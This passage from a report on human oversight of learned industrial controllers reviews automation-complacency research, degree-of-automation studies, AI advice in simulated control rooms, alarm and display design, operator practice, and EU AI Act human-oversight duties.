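- **Knowledge of the plant.** People remember what they use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
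- **A picture of the current situation.** Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation.

Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift, so they missed about 3,360 chances to practise during the 840-hour trial. The people who supervised the trial still had their earlier experience, but new staff will not have that experience. Bainbridge also worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

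Even skilled operators find it difficult to monitor an automatic controller. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than its operators, the operators will struggle to tell when it is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that they can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable.

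The argument applies less strongly to a chiller plant than to the column at Yokkaichi. Automatic rules had chosen the chiller plant's setpoints for years, so its operators had little manual practice to lose. A learned controller mainly makes it harder for them to predict what the plant will do next.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Their skill was part of their status, and watching a machine is dull. A high number of overrides may therefore partly reflect how operators feel about the controller.

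### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people miss more failures when they get used to automation. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

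For some participants, the automatic system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

The experiment mainly compared people whose system had constant reliability with people whose system's reliability changed. The constant group included people whose system was always poor, so steady behaviour may have been enough to make people stop checking. Readers often take the experiment to show that people trust reliable machines too much, but this comparison may not support that conclusion.

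When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they noticed them very efficiently, however reliable the automatic system was. If a company uses a learned controller to give each operator more equipment to look after, its operators will be closer to the conditions in which people missed failures.

The sessions were short, and failures were far more frequent than in a working plant, where an operator may wait months for a learned controller to do something dangerous. The experiment supports the idea that attention drifts, but it cannot be used to predict how often a plant operator would miss a failure.

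### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same task. Automation counted as greater if it did more of a given step, or if it also covered later steps, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. Three of the meta-analysis's four authors later defended it in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall further.

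Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, it calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. For example, three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If people performed better with more automation in all three pairs, tau is 1. If they performed better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

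| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked and to leave them worse off when it failed. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

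The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the more automated version chose or recommended an action as well as analysing information. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. A learned controller under supervisory control is more automated still, since it both chooses actions and carries them out. But the −0.90 figure is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a breakdown.

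Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex control room from a general scale of automation, and would rather develop design principles from observations of such settings.

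*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) gives the optimistic side some support. In a simulated complex control environment, participants reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, but a middle level gave much of the benefit and might cost less. These were disruptions of the plant, though, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation.

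The disagreement affects how much a company should rely on its operators. The experiments give good reason to test at each plant whether experts can recover from a learned controller's failure before relying on them to do so, although the results do not establish that experts will fail.

### Reinforcement learning as an adviser

Two papers from a European research project tested AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Participants faced three faults. In two, a methanol tank lost pressure because its nitrogen supply had failed. In the third, a cooling fault set off many alarms at once and could have overheated the reactor.

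*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an AI panel. One program identified the likely fault and showed a shortened procedure. When the procedure called for a precise control value, a second program, trained by RL, suggested one, which the participant still had to enter.

The study had 47 participants, although the sizes given for the two groups, 23 and 25, add up to 48. People with the panel reacted and recovered faster, saw fewer alarms and reported less workload. But they were less aware of the situation and performed worse overall, and both groups had about the same number of serious consequences. The abstract nevertheless reports that awareness increased. That claim may refer to a pattern within the AI group, where people who followed the advice more closely tended to be more aware.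 This is only a correlation, and capable participants may have been better at both.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, separated the effects of different kinds of help. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them. Each group after the first had everything the previous group had, plus one addition.

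| Addition | Two tank faults | Reactor fault with many alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Little difference | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response in one fault | Little difference |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, better overall performance | No significant change in errors (p = 0.176) |

The AI advice helped with the simpler faults but made little measurable difference with the hardest one. That fits Bainbridge's concern, since operators most need help in the hardest cases. However, the groups were small, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

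The result for alarm priorities is promising but, again, uncertain. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach p = 0.05 by chance, so the result needs repeating.

The two papers use the same simulator and faults and probably share some participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Both also tested advice, where the operator enters a suggested value and sees its effect. Someone supervising a learned controller may go weeks without doing either.

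### Alarm limits and priorities

Because people are poor at staying vigilant, Bainbridge proposes using alarms to detect problems. She adds that someone must still notice when the alarm system fails, and that too many flashing lights confuse people.

It is easy to underestimate how much work alarms create. If an operator needs three minutes to deal with each alarm, 20 an hour take up all of the operator's time. If ten arrive at once, the last one waits almost half an hour. Prioritizing alarms helps by putting the dangerous one first. Of the four replies to Bainbridge's criticism discussed here, prioritization has the most direct support from the formaldehyde experiments.

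A learned controller can make old alarm settings useless. Suppose an alarm sounds at 44°F because the conventional controller normally kept the water at 42°F. If the learned controller saves energy by holding the water at 44.5°F, the alarm will be on all day. Operators will silence it and may then miss a real problem. Raising the alarm to 44.8°F stops the noise but leaves operators less than half as much time to respond before the water reaches 45°F. The team should review alarm settings before it widens a controller's operating range, and weigh the shorter warnings against the energy savings.

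### Displays of intent and remaining margin

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a heat exchanger slowly gets dirty. The learned controller keeps the supply water at 44°F by raising the condenser water flow from 3,000 to 4,000 and then 5,000 gallons a minute. The temperature display looks normal throughout. When the flow reaches its maximum of 5,400, the controller can't raise it any further and the supply water starts to warm.

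An operator who sees only the temperature gets no warning. A display of the remaining margin would show the spare flow falling from 2,400 gallons a minute to 1,400 and then 400. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for this kind of unusual movement and "fail obviously".

A display of intent shows what the controller is about to do and why. For BCOOLER, it could show the next setpoints, the predicted peak temperature over the next 15 minutes and the limit the action comes closest to. It could not show a plan for the afternoon, because the controller chooses only one action at a time.

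Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that make automation easier to follow. The displays helped when individual components were automated, but in a third experiment the benefits did not appear when the automation itself carried out the steps of a procedure. They therefore advise caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. A learned controller that coordinates a dozen settings is more like the automation of a procedure than of a single component, so a good display is worth having but may not keep operators ready to take over.

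### Practice and planned handovers

Bainbridge suggests preserving operators' skills by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems.

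Short practice sessions may not preserve much skill when the process is slow. In an hour of manual control at Yokkaichi, an operator would make about four valve adjustments, compared with 32 in a full shift before automation. A simulator could fit many more adjustments into the same hour and include faults that would be dangerous to create on the column. Live practice also reduces the savings from automation. If a controller saves 13% and the plant runs without it for one hour in eight, the saving drops to about 11%.

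Planned handovers give operators time to catch up on the state of the plant. A team could announce the switch half an hour ahead, show the current settings and any machines that are out of service, and let the operator take over while conditions are calm. Practising this would also show whether the fallback works. Luo and colleagues switched controllers daily for three months, but they switched from one automatic system to another and did not measure how the staff performed.

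Regular periods without the controller might also keep operators alert without making them distrust it. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing, but deliberately making a controller unreliable would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warns, operators would stop trusting it.

Bainbridge suggests practice but reports no trial of it, and there appears to be no published test of practice or planned handovers in a plant with a learned controller. A company could run such a test fairly cheaply by training two groups of operators differently and giving both the same unannounced faults on a simulator six months later.

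### Automating abnormal situations

Honeywell's Experion Cognition, a control system platform introduced in June 2026, goes further by using AI agents to detect and respond to some of the abnormal conditions that Bainbridge expected people to handle. Honeywell demonstrated it live at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). It is unclear whether the agents use RL.

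The claims come from the two companies. Honeywell's head of process automation, Jim Masso, said the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production". Borouge said a proof of concept showed potential for higher efficiency and reliability, and planned more work before deciding whether to use it more widely. The announcement doesn't include error rates, the number of interventions or the length of the trial.

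Honeywell also expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and to help less experienced people run a plant like veterans. This could work well in situations the agents handle correctly, and it addresses a shortage of experienced staff. But the situations they mishandle would be rarer and probably harder, and operators would face them with more equipment to watch and less practice. A buyer evaluating the product would want to see how inexperienced operators perform both when the agents work and when they are wrong or unavailable.

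### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the 2024 text, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
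- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a stop button in an unstaffed control room would not be enough.

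The experiments suggest that the duty to be aware of automation bias will be the hardest to meet, because someone can know about the bias and still miss a failure after 20 uneventful minutes. The stop button also needs care because a data centre has to keep cooling its servers. Stopping the AI safely means handing control to the conventional controller while the chillers keep running.

An industrial controller can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a safety component used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent assessment. A safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails.

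| System, if used in the EU | Probable status under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Energy-saving controller for an office chiller plant | Not high-risk, since office cooling is not on the list and the controller has no safety function |
| Cooling controller for a critical data centre | Unclear, since the sector is on the list but the controller may not be a safety component |
| Controller for a distillation column | Not high-risk as infrastructure, but possibly as part of a regulated product |
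| Learned detector that shuts down part of a gas supply network | High-risk, since it performs a safety function in a listed sector |

The data centre is the difficult case. Its cooling controller is meant to save energy, but a bad failure could damage the servers, which might satisfy the second half of the definition. The Act's introduction suggests that the controller is not a safety component, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as protecting the system without being necessary for it to function. Its example is the control of fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An owner could also argue that the local check and the fallback prevent a failed controller from endangering anything, in which case the legal question would depend partly on how good those safeguards are.

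The Digital Omnibus amendments, which were in force by 29 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any plant. A company classifying a controller now should use the amended text, particularly if the controller is part of a product with its own safety law.

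Under the 2024 text, a system that is on the market before the duties apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A controller with a fixed model could therefore stay outside the rules for years. It is much less clear whether daily retraining adds up to a significant change in design.
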